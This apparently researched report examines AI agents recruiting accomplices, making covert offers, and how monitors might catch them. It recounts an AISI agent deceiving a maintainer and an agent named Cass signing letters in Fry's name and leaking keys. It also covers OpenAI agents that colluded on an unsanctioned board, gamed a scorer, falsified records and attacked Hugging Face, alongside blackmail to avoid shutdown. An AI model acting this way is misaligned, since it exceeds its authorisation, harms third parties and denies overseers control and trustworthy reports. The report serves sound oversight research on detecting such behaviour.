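Experts disagreed about how much the incident reveals. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that people had asked a system to hack and it had done so, so talk of an AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators have not authorised. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a lack of monitoring as the failure common to that summer's incidents.

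Mitchell's point is strongest for the technical part of the attack, since the assignment was to break into a simulated network. It explains less about the invented people, because the agent itself chose to deceive a volunteer. An operator with a harmless task could face the same problem if the agent decides that a person stands in its way, although the AISI incident cannot show how often that would happen.

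Newer models behaved much better in the October replays. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic cites improved training as a possible cause, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The same doubt applies to the later blackmail results.

A third-party review may help settle some of this. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR carry one out and that the two were still working out its scope. In late October, XenoSpectrum still described the review as upcoming.

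### An agent with a bank card and a deadline

The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry gave an agent far more ordinary work. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) summarises the video about the experiment on her YouTube channel. Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave the agent, which named itself Cass, an email account, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks to do it.

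They asked Cass to report a pothole in London. It filed the complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name. Later, they told it to run an online mug shop and threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, saying that it was an AI and would be deleted if it failed. It also pitched the mugs to the Science Museum, but it sold none.

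The plea to the editor was a persuasion attempt, but not obviously manipulation. Cass did face the deadline Fry's team had set, and it admitted to being an AI. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong, and writing to journalists is a normal way to promote a shop. The contents of the letter to the MP were probably harmless, but the letter was a much clearer breach because Cass used Fry's name without her permission. A monitor could have flagged it by comparing each message's recipient and signature with what Fry had authorised, without judging whether the letter was persuasive.

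Cass also gave in to pressure. Fry's team told it not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George, who was really Fry on another phone. When George claimed that it would lose its memory unless it disclosed everything, Cass gave him passwords and access keys and posted them on a public website. As in Raghav's experiment, a plain text search of outgoing messages for the secrets could have stopped this.

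This was an informal demonstration with one agent, made for an audience, and it provides no rates. However, the setting was closer to ordinary business than AISI's exercise was, and unauthorised messages still appeared within two weeks.

### Whether any AI has offered a bribe unprompted

None of these cases contains an unprompted bribe to a real person. AISI describes invented identities, false endorsements and pressure, but no offer of payment to the maintainer or anyone else. Cass had a payment card, but Human Resources Director mentions no attempt to pay a person for help.

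A few of the cases come close to bribery. The blackmailing models offered silence in return for staying switched on, which is a threat rather than a bribe. Claude Opus 4.6 offered its simulated suppliers exclusive business in exchange for a discount, which suppliers may legitimately give. The working repair that accompanied the malicious code was valuable to the maintainer, but the agent used it to disguise the code, not to reward the maintainer for breaking a rule. In Raghav's trials, one agent proposed trades for a secret, but the experiment had supplied the tactic.

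These cases do not rule out that an AI has offered a bribe, because the large searches that followed the summer's incidents were for other things. iTnews reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts in an audit for behaviour comparable to the July incident. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had selected for signs of internet access. That first scan could have missed an agent offering money to a simulated colleague.

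The available cases also give little reason to expect agents to try payment first. The AISI agent needed a stranger's approval and tried to get it with a useful repair, false names and invented supporters, none of which required money. A monitor that looked mainly for suspicious payments would have missed the campaign.

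## Recruitment among AI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Two weeks before the AISI agent began pressing a real maintainer, AI agents at OpenAI recruited one another on a much larger scale. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the public evidence comes from two August 2026 reports, a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

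### How the agents found one another

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

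An agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave notes for other agents on an internal service they all used, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Newcomers often reacted with excitement in their private reasoning, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!"

The agents' training probably made this more likely. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had also trained to be persistent. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to this model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

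### Recruiters and the agents they pressed

The agents soon worked out the hidden strings without using the specified weaknesses, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail them for it. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer. The agents began working together to find out how the scorer operated, and some of their experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them.

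One agent with a large budget (the amount of work it could do before its run ended) became a leading coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It often assigned a long-running agent to be a recruiter. The recruiter then looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run the risky experiments.

Agents seeking a volunteer argued that volunteering would risk little and could help the group a lot. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably wreck its own task, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A second agent told the first that it was already poisoned, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead.

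Another agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to sacrifice its run immediately. It concluded that its own chances were probably close to zero and agreed. The investigators could not establish how either experiment ended. As in Raghav's laboratory test, an agent that was reluctant at first could still give in.

The recruiters' main argument was wrong, although they seem to have believed it. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, so a poisoned agent could have passed with the answer it already had. A lie detector would probably have missed this sincere mistake. A fact-checker would have caught it only if it knew how OpenAI scored the test.

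Some volunteers lost their runs. One agent urged another to try something that might permanently end the second agent's run, and the second agent's record stops right after it announced the attempt. Others then posted warnings not to repeat the test. Some agents put their own task first. The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment prepared a version itself, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit.

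### How the attack drew in hundreds

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of earlier test runs stored there. On 10 July, one agent posted working login details for several Hugging Face accounts, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the method and shared it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

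Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. The investigators also had AI analysts classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
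|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, only a quarter of the agents joined because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour. Many of the others apparently joined on their own initiative after reading what their peers had found.

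This weakens the exposure argument, which assumed that an AI approached people one at a time. On the board, a single post could reach hundreds of agents, and nearly all of them were willing to join, so a monitor would have had far fewer recruiting messages to catch for each recruit.

Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others, but this motive was more prominent in the risky experiments, where the agent that volunteered often had nothing to gain. One agent set up a script to send information to the board after its own run ended, and called this altruistic. Another reasoned that it should "obey collective". The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the group's work while contributing nothing.

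Other agents' example also helped agents overcome their scruples. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The 90% figure is weak evidence of how readily AI agents in general would join an attack. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part in the board, and most of those had impossible tasks. Agents that had been on the board for hours were already used to working together on ways to cheat. Most of the attackers also ran on the persistent internal model.

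### Refusals, and whether anyone told a human

Outright refusals were rare. One agent saw signs that another had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face and decided not to take part. A different agent chose for ethical reasons not to delete or restart the company's machines, but kept using login details it had no right to use.

In another case, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), so it asked the other agents on the unsanctioned board for consent or a veto. The only check on the email was a veto from one of them, which the first agent obeyed.

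Other agents asked for access to private datasets through Hugging Face, and a few of the requests succeeded. One agent chose among stolen accounts for its request, looking for one that seemed well established and therefore more likely to win approval. A monitor that read only the text of such a request might have found nothing wrong with it.

Wijk and colleagues also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted a human. Some thought it was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead.

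A recruitment attempt that reaches more agents should have a higher chance of being reported, but these 1,200 agents were mostly copies of one model in much the same situation, so they tended to stay silent for the same reasons. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that none would report would have been about six in a million. An easy way to contact the operators might have helped the few that considered reporting. The rest would probably have needed instructions or training to do so.

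### What a monitor would have had to look for

The recruiters appealed to a shared benefit, information that might help many agents pass the test. They did not offer money, so a monitor looking for payments would have missed them, as in the AISI incident. The investigators also found a few explicit trades, such as one agent offering to keep a process running for another in return for the same. These covert offers left no payment record either.

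A monitor that flagged requests would have done better but still missed much of what drew agents in. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages automatically and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, 19,000 that asked questions or made requests, and 3,800 that coordinated work. A post announcing a new way into Hugging Face might contain no request, yet it could attract more agents than a direct appeal. A monitor for recruitment would therefore have to consider what readers are likely to do after reading a message, as well as any request it contains.

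Investigators also struggled to interpret many of the messages without the surrounding context, because they were strings of capital letters, abbreviations and technical terms. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, so the style does not appear to have been steganography. A monitor built on an unrelated model might still have had trouble following the messages.

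However, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so it could treat any message between them as a breach without understanding its content. A company whose agents are allowed to talk to others cannot use this rule. The purchasing agent has to email contractors, so its monitor must judge the purpose of each email.

### Ten weeks of signals

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. The table combines the two reports' accounts of how the board developed and how people responded.

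| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an early board, asking others for a missing file | None reported |
| Around 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious network scanning, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using a message board | On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
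| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the shared service, and staff find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service, which wipes the board, and lets cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents create new boards | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
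| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff start stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, which confirms that the same details were involved in its incident |

OpenAI's responders received no alert about the new boards, or about the attack while it was under way, and no agent reported either. The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack had ended and concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI monitored some of its models' private reasoning, but had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. Better monitoring of messages or reasoning could have provided the missing warnings.

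People saw other signals but did not act on them, or dealt with only part of the problem. The team that observed the board in May had direct evidence of unauthorised communication. By 27 June, responders knew that an evaluation was using a message board, but they let it continue. A more accurate monitor would not have helped much with either decision, because someone at OpenAI already had the information.

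OpenAI responded more seriously in early July, removing the agents' login credentials and blocking the known weaknesses in the shared service. But the incident response leaders did not yet recognise that the board existed or that communication between agents mattered. They treated the episode as a break-in, and agents had a new board running two days after the rebuild. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board was available, so wiping the messages did not remove the habit of using a board.

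Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out belonged to later runs. But it could have given staff time to ask why isolated agents were talking to one another. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's new procedures address this failure. Monitors of the models' reasoning now aim to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes an alert harder to explain away, but frequent false alarms would interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

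### OpenAI's test with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its product safeguards would have caught the attack. One safeguard, auto-review, has a second model check tool calls that need special permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records of agents involved in the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions" in each record tested. OpenAI does not give a percentage, the number of records or a false-alarm rate.

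The result is partly encouraging because a reviewer that caught most of the dangerous actions in each run would have had repeated chances to stop the attack, which lasted for days and involved many actions.

A test on past records is still weaker evidence than detection at the time, because OpenAI already knew that these runs contained an attack. A live reviewer would have had to find them among tens of thousands of others. A reviewer that flagged every action would also have passed this test, so the missing false-alarm rate matters, especially in an evaluation like ExploitGym, where the assigned work is hacking. OpenAI says that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe, but a filter that flags hacking in general would not distinguish the attack on Hugging Face from the assigned work.

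The records are also fixed, so they cannot show what the agent would have done if auto-review had blocked an action during the attack. It might have given up, tried another route or asked the board for help. The test also leaves out the human response. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the right evaluation, but the run continued.

The claim covers dangerous actions in general, and OpenAI gives no separate result for recruitment. Agents could post to the board with the same minimal permissions they needed to install software. Since auto-review checks tool calls that need special permissions, it might have caught the attack without examining the messages that recruited agents for it.

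OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its expanded monitoring of the models' reasoning. It says the current system would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This would have been early enough to prevent the attack. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened, and it again gives no false-alarm rate.

In preliminary tests, giving models the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. If this result holds up, clear limits might prevent more attacks of this kind than a monitor would catch. However, the tests used ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI does not say whether the models also faced hundreds of other agents urging them to join in.

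### Limits of the independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. It also limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, so they did not examine the early boards in May or the activity that finally set off the alert on 19 July.

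The investigators' evidence about the attack itself is much more complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. After they raised the problem, the company provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators estimate that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, and the investigators could not rule out falsification they had missed.

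The investigators' reliance on AI analysts particularly affects the classifications of why agents joined. The investigators also could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Outsiders therefore cannot replay this attack, the way AISI and Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 attack, to see how many agents would still have joined without the recruiters' messages. The evidence about motives comes from what the agents wrote at the time.

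OpenAI could remove non-public information from the independent report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they disclosed in the report any removal of information important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

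## What the detection of bribery and recruitment among humans shows

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which never reported one another to a human, people do report dishonest colleagues. Their tips uncover more workplace fraud than any other method, according to *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a worldwide survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. The investigators described 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Corruption, which includes bribes, kickbacks and conflicts of interest, featured in 45% of the cases.

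### How workplace fraud comes to light

| How the organisation first detected the fraud | Share of cases | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
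| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | not given |

Automated monitoring was the first to detect few of the frauds in this table, even though many of the victims had it. In the six regions outside North America and Western Europe, 45% to 56% of victims used proactive data monitoring, but automated monitoring was the first to detect only 1% to 4% of the frauds. If half of all the victims had such a system, it was the first to detect roughly 6% of the frauds at those that did.

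But the survey probably understates what monitoring can do. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, so frauds that monitoring caught while they were small would rarely appear. When automated monitoring did catch a fraud, it also did so faster than a tip. And a system that checks transactions would not see the purchasing agent's email about the server, but a language model could read it.

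Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The contractor in the server example is a vendor, so he belongs to a group that supplies relatively few tips. Organisations with a formal reporting channel detected frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that have one may also be better run in other ways.

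### Frauds that nobody found

These percentages describe only discovered frauds. ACFE accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. Suppose 1,000 frauds occur and organisations discover 100 of them, including 43 through tips. Tips then account for 43% of the known frauds but only 4.3% of all frauds. Nobody knows how many frauds go undiscovered, so we can't treat 43% as the probability that a witness will report a fraud.

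Bribery is especially hard to discover because neither the payer nor the recipient has an interest in disclosing it. *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (OECD, 2017) examined 263 schemes to bribe foreign officials that had ended in sanctions between 1999 and June 2017. In 55% of them, the researchers could not establish how the authorities had first found out. Companies reported themselves in 22%, requests for legal assistance between countries revealed 7%, and whistleblowers and the media revealed 2% each.

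Whistleblowers seem much less important in the OECD's data than tips do in ACFE's survey, partly because ACFE asked how the organisation found out, while the OECD asked how the authorities did. A company has to discover a bribe before it can report itself, and it most often discovers it through an internal audit, according to Brink News' *Detecting Bribery of Foreign Officials*. An employee's tip may have prompted some of those audits. Companies also have a reason to come forward, because several countries consider self-reporting when deciding whether to settle a case without a full trial.

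An absence of known cases is weak evidence that no bribery took place. By the end of 2024, the 46 countries in the OECD's anti-bribery convention had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings. But 16 of the countries had never reported a sanction of any kind, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). Companies from these countries probably did pay bribes that went undetected or unpunished. A company whose monitor has never flagged a covert offer should be similarly cautious about concluding that its agents have made none.

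A contractor who accepts a covert offer has the same reason to keep quiet as someone who takes a bribe, so operators are more likely to hear about an offer from a contractor who refused it.

### Whether more accomplices lead to faster detection

In ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection whether it involved one, two, or three or more perpetrators. The figures show no sign of the earlier detection that the exposure argument predicts for schemes with more participants. Larger groups stole much more in that time, with a median loss of $324,000 for three or more perpetrators, compared with $55,000 for one.

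One explanation is that accomplices help hide a fraud, even though they also create more chances for someone to expose it. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily. For example, a rule that two employees must approve each payment does little if both are part of the scheme.

The survey also leaves out many of the people who refuse to help, and the exposure argument relies heavily on them. If an employee reports a scheme as soon as someone invites him to join, it will probably end before it causes much loss, so an investigator is unlikely to choose it as their largest case. ACFE's figures are therefore compatible with a high risk of exposure during recruitment. But they suggest that operators should not count on an AI's helpers to expose it once they have agreed to take part.

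### How often people report a bribe

The closest available figure for how often people report an improper approach comes from a 2023 survey of Nigerians by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and Nigeria's statistics bureau. Of those who had paid a bribe, 8.6% reported it to an official institution, up from 3.6% in 2019 (UN Information Service, 2024). The rate was 13.4% in the northern zones and 1.7% in the southern ones, according to First Daily's *70% of Nigerians refused to pay bribes in 2023*.

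The table applies these rates to an AI that approaches several people. It leaves out the monitor and assumes that each recipient decides independently.

| Reporting rate | Chance that nobody reports any of five approaches | Approaches needed before a report is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (southern zones, 2023) | 92% | 41 |
| 3.6% (all Nigeria, 2019) | 83% | 19 |
| 8.6% (all Nigeria, 2023) | 64% | 8 |
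| 13.4% (northern zones, 2023) | 49% | 5 |

The earlier calculations of an AI's chance of escaping notice used reporting rates of 20% and 5%. The 5% rate is within the Nigerian range, but 20% looks optimistic. At any of these rates, relying only on recipients to report would be a weak safeguard against an AI that needed only a few helpers.

A contractor might be more likely to report an AI than these figures suggest, because the reporting rate covers only people who paid. They may have feared getting into trouble themselves, and someone who refused would have less to hide. More than 70% of the people asked for a bribe turned down at least one request, but 38% of those who refused said they suffered negative consequences. A contractor who relies on the company for work might also decide it is safer to decline the £300 and say nothing.

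The survey also counts people rather than bribes. Someone who paid five bribes and reported one counts as having reported, so the share of bribes reported is probably lower. Nigerian officials were also demanding money from the public, whereas the purchasing agent would be offering it. A contractor who gains £300 does not have the grievance of someone who has lost money.

Reporting rates may depend on whether anyone acts on the reports. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of Nigerian bribery reports that led to a formal procedure rose from 16% to 45%, while the share that led to no follow-up fell from 34% to 17%. The UN Information Service suggests that people may have reported more because institutions took complaints more seriously and were easier to reach. Two survey rounds cannot establish the cause, but a company that wants contractors to report its agents should at least respond to their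 reports.

A company could measure its own reporting rate by having an agent make improper offers to contractors who have agreed to occasional tests, then counting how many report them. Many companies already run similar tests by sending their staff fake phishing emails. The measured rate might be too high, because contractors who know about the tests would be more alert. Phishing tests are an imperfect guide to covert offers, since a phishing email usually comes from a stranger or an impostor, while the agent really does represent the contractor's client.

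### Screening messages and payments in finance

Financial firms come closest to monitoring people's outbound communications in the way proposed for AI. Rules in the United States and the European Union require many of them to keep records of their staff's business messages. Firms commonly use software to search these records for suspicious phrases or unusual patterns, and compliance staff review what it flags. An employee can avoid the search by using a private phone or meeting someone in person.

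Banks also screen their customers' payments for signs of money laundering. Software might flag a payment because of its size, its destination or a sudden change in the customer's habits. An analyst then reviews the alert and decides whether to report it to the country's financial intelligence unit, a government body that collects such reports and passes the promising ones to investigators.

This screening has directly uncovered few known cases of foreign bribery. Financial intelligence units were the source of detection for only 2% of the 263 schemes in the OECD study, though the true share could be higher because the source was unknown for more than half of the schemes. The units may also have helped with cases that began elsewhere, by tracing money once investigators had a suspect. An AI's operators could likewise use payment records to follow up a suspicious email, even if the payments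 themselves triggered no alert.

Banks and other financial firms still depend heavily on tips to find fraud by their own staff. Tips uncovered 40% of the 439 cases from this industry in ACFE's survey, close to the 43% for all industries. The median fraud in this industry lasted eight months, compared with twelve overall. Closer monitoring might explain the shorter duration, but so might stricter regulation or the kinds of fraud that bank employees commit.

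Neither source can establish precision, the share of alerts that prove useful. ACFE collected only confirmed frauds, so its data could not include false alarms. The OECD study has the same limit, because it started from bribery schemes that had already led to sanctions. The 3% and 2% are therefore shares of known cases.

### Comparing AI agents with human insiders

Security specialists already have a framework for employees who misuse their position, and *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies it to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well for an AI.

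Organisations apply some safeguards before trusting someone and others afterwards. Most of the later safeguards have a direct equivalent for AI, including access limits, reporting channels, automated monitoring and investigating leads. The earlier ones transfer less easily because an AI has no criminal record or employment history to check, so an organisation has to rely on tests of the model and on what the developer discloses about it.

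Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones. An AI works faster, its training data probably includes every publicly known insider case, and people may not understand its behaviour well enough to recognise warning signs. They also call the evidence on both kinds of insider "flimsy", so the comparison is more useful for suggesting safeguards than for predicting how well they will work.

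Some of Martin and Mercer's reassurances are now out of date. They thought an AI was unlikely to turn against an organisation solely because it was about to be decommissioned, since current language models are not self-aware. Anthropic's blackmail simulation, published later in 2025, suggests that an AI does not need self-awareness to resist a shutdown. They also observed that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, but the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board later did.

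### Signs that an AI lacks

Fraud investigators often notice warning signs in a person's behaviour before they understand the fraud. In ACFE's survey, 84% of perpetrators showed at least one such sign, most commonly living beyond their means (39%) or financial difficulties (29%). Most of these signs have no equivalent in an AI agent, which has no personal finances or family life.

Losing these warning signs may matter less than the 84% figure suggests. The investigators listed the signs after they knew who was guilty, and ACFE did not ask how many honest employees showed the same ones. Many people have money troubles without stealing from their employer, so a company that investigated everyone with a warning sign would mostly investigate innocent people.

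An unusually close association with a vendor or customer could still be a useful sign for AI. It appeared in 17% of all cases and 29% of corruption cases. An operator could look for something similar in an agent's records, such as a contractor who keeps getting extensions or better terms than others doing the same work. The agent might have a good reason for preferring that contractor, so the pattern would justify a closer look at their messages but not an accusation.

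### Records, copies and volume

An operator can keep everything an AI writes through the company's systems and read it again years later with a better monitor. No employer has such a complete record of an employee's conversations. But the record is useful only if the agent can't change it. In ACFE's survey, 28% of frauds involved altered electronic documents or files, and only 11% involved no concealment. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own records, so operators should store the originals where agents can't access them.

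An operator can also copy an AI and put the copies in the same situation hundreds of times, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack, whereas an employer cannot recreate the situation in which an employee first took a bribe. Martin and Mercer suggest that an organisation with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, while assessing a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. This advantage shrinks if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, though people on probation may also behave better than usual.

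An AI can send more messages than a person, which makes it more likely to be reported but also more likely to find help before anyone acts on a report. An agent that sent improper offers to 100 strangers would almost certainly provoke at least one report, even if only 8.6% of recipients were willing to report it. But it could send all 100 within minutes, and if five people agreed, it might get the help it wanted before anyone read the first complaint. The typical fraud in ACFE's survey went on for a year, while the AISI agent's main attack lasted about 34 hours. Operators therefore cannot rely on the audits and tips that eventually catch human fraudsters unless they also delay what the agent sends or limit how many new people it contacts.

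### Making use of outsiders' reports

The success of tips among humans is a reason to give the people an agent contacts an easy way to reach its operators. Demir, the student who spotted the AISI agent's malicious code, had no such way. A company could have its mail system add a line to each of the agent's messages, saying that an AI wrote the message and giving an address for complaints. The agent could not remove this line from its ordinary email, but it could avoid the line by finding another way to send messages. Online forms and email were the most common formal channels for tips in ACFE's survey, so a simple web page would probably be enough.

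Tips from colleagues will be harder to replace. Employees supplied more than half of the tips in the survey, often because they worked close enough to the fraud to notice it. A company that replaces its purchasing department with AI agents removes the people most likely to notice unusual payments to one contractor. Unless other agents take over that role, the company will depend more on customers and vendors, who see only their own dealings with the agent.

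## False alarms and the cost of monitoring at scale

A company that uses AI agents has fewer employees who might report a suspicious payment, so it relies more on its monitor. Someone then has to review what the monitor flags. When covert offers are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and reviewing them can cost far more than running the monitor.

### A million messages a day

Suppose a company's agents send a million messages a day, ten of which contain covert offers. Its monitor catches 82% of the covert offers and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. These rates are only illustrative, because they come from Raghav's laboratory test, where the probe was predicting leaks of a secret rather than covert offers.

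The monitor flags about eight of the ten covert offers, along with 50,000 innocent messages. Reviewing the flagged messages at five minutes each takes about 4,200 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 500 people. The table shows how this workload changes with the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent messages flagged per day | Review time per day | Flags for each real offer found |
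|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 4,200 hours | 6,100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 830 hours | 1,220 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 84 hours | 123 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 hours | 13 |

The table keeps the detection rate at 82% throughout, which is generous, because a monitor with a stricter threshold usually misses more real offers.

Küsters, who works on digital policy at the Centre for European Policy think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in one record afterwards is very different from raising a useful alert among millions of records. He considers the difficulty of raising such alerts a basic weakness of monitoring AI models' reasoning, and he thinks nobody has solved it yet.

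The Hugging Face incident is a poor example of it, though. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in that evaluation used the message board. If there were 30,000 agents, the base rate was 4%, and about two in five flags from a monitor with the same 82% and 5% rates would have been correct. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on those evaluations. Küsters's warning applies much better to a company's ordinary email, where covert offers would probably be far rarer.

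### How much the monitor reads

The computing cost depends mainly on how much text the monitor reads. Providers of language models charge by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to finish a job, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of what it has read and written. A monitor that rereads the whole history after every step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. The total is

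1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050,000 tokens

Reading each step once takes 100,000 tokens. If the agent sends five messages of 300 tokens each during the job, reading only those messages takes 1,500 tokens.

The table shows the cost of these choices and of two compromises, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. At five messages per job, a million messages a day come from 200,000 jobs.

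| What the monitor reads | Tokens per job | Cost per job | Cost per million messages | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history after every step | 5,050,000 | $5.05 | $1,010,000 | No context |
| Whole history whenever the agent sends a message | 300,000 | $0.30 | $60,000 | Warnings between messages |
| Whole history once, at the end | 100,000 | $0.10 | $20,000 | The chance to stop a message |
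| Each step once, on its own | 100,000 | $0.10 | $20,000 | Connections between steps |
| Outgoing messages only | 1,500 | $0.0015 | $300 | Instructions, replies and tool results |

The second row assumes that the agent sends its messages at even intervals, after steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.

In the server example, a monitor that checks each step in isolation reads the £300 offer and the shutdown instruction separately, so it cannot compare them. Rereading the history only when the agent sends a message solves this and costs about a seventeenth as much as rereading it after every step.

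Caching reduces the cost of rereading, because a provider can store its processed version of text that a model has already read and charge less to reuse it. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, checking the whole history after every step costs about $0.60 per job instead of $5.05, because only 100,000 of the tokens are new. That is still about $119,000 for a million messages.

A monitor that costs less to run may cost more overall, because the company also pays people to review its flags. At an assumed $40 an hour, review costs about $167,000 a day with a 5% false-alarm rate and $3,400 with a 0.1% rate. If having the monitor read the full history before each message lowered the rate from 5% to 0.1%, the extra $60,000 or so of computing would save over $160,000 of review. A company would have to test whether the added context reduces its own monitor's false alarms that much.

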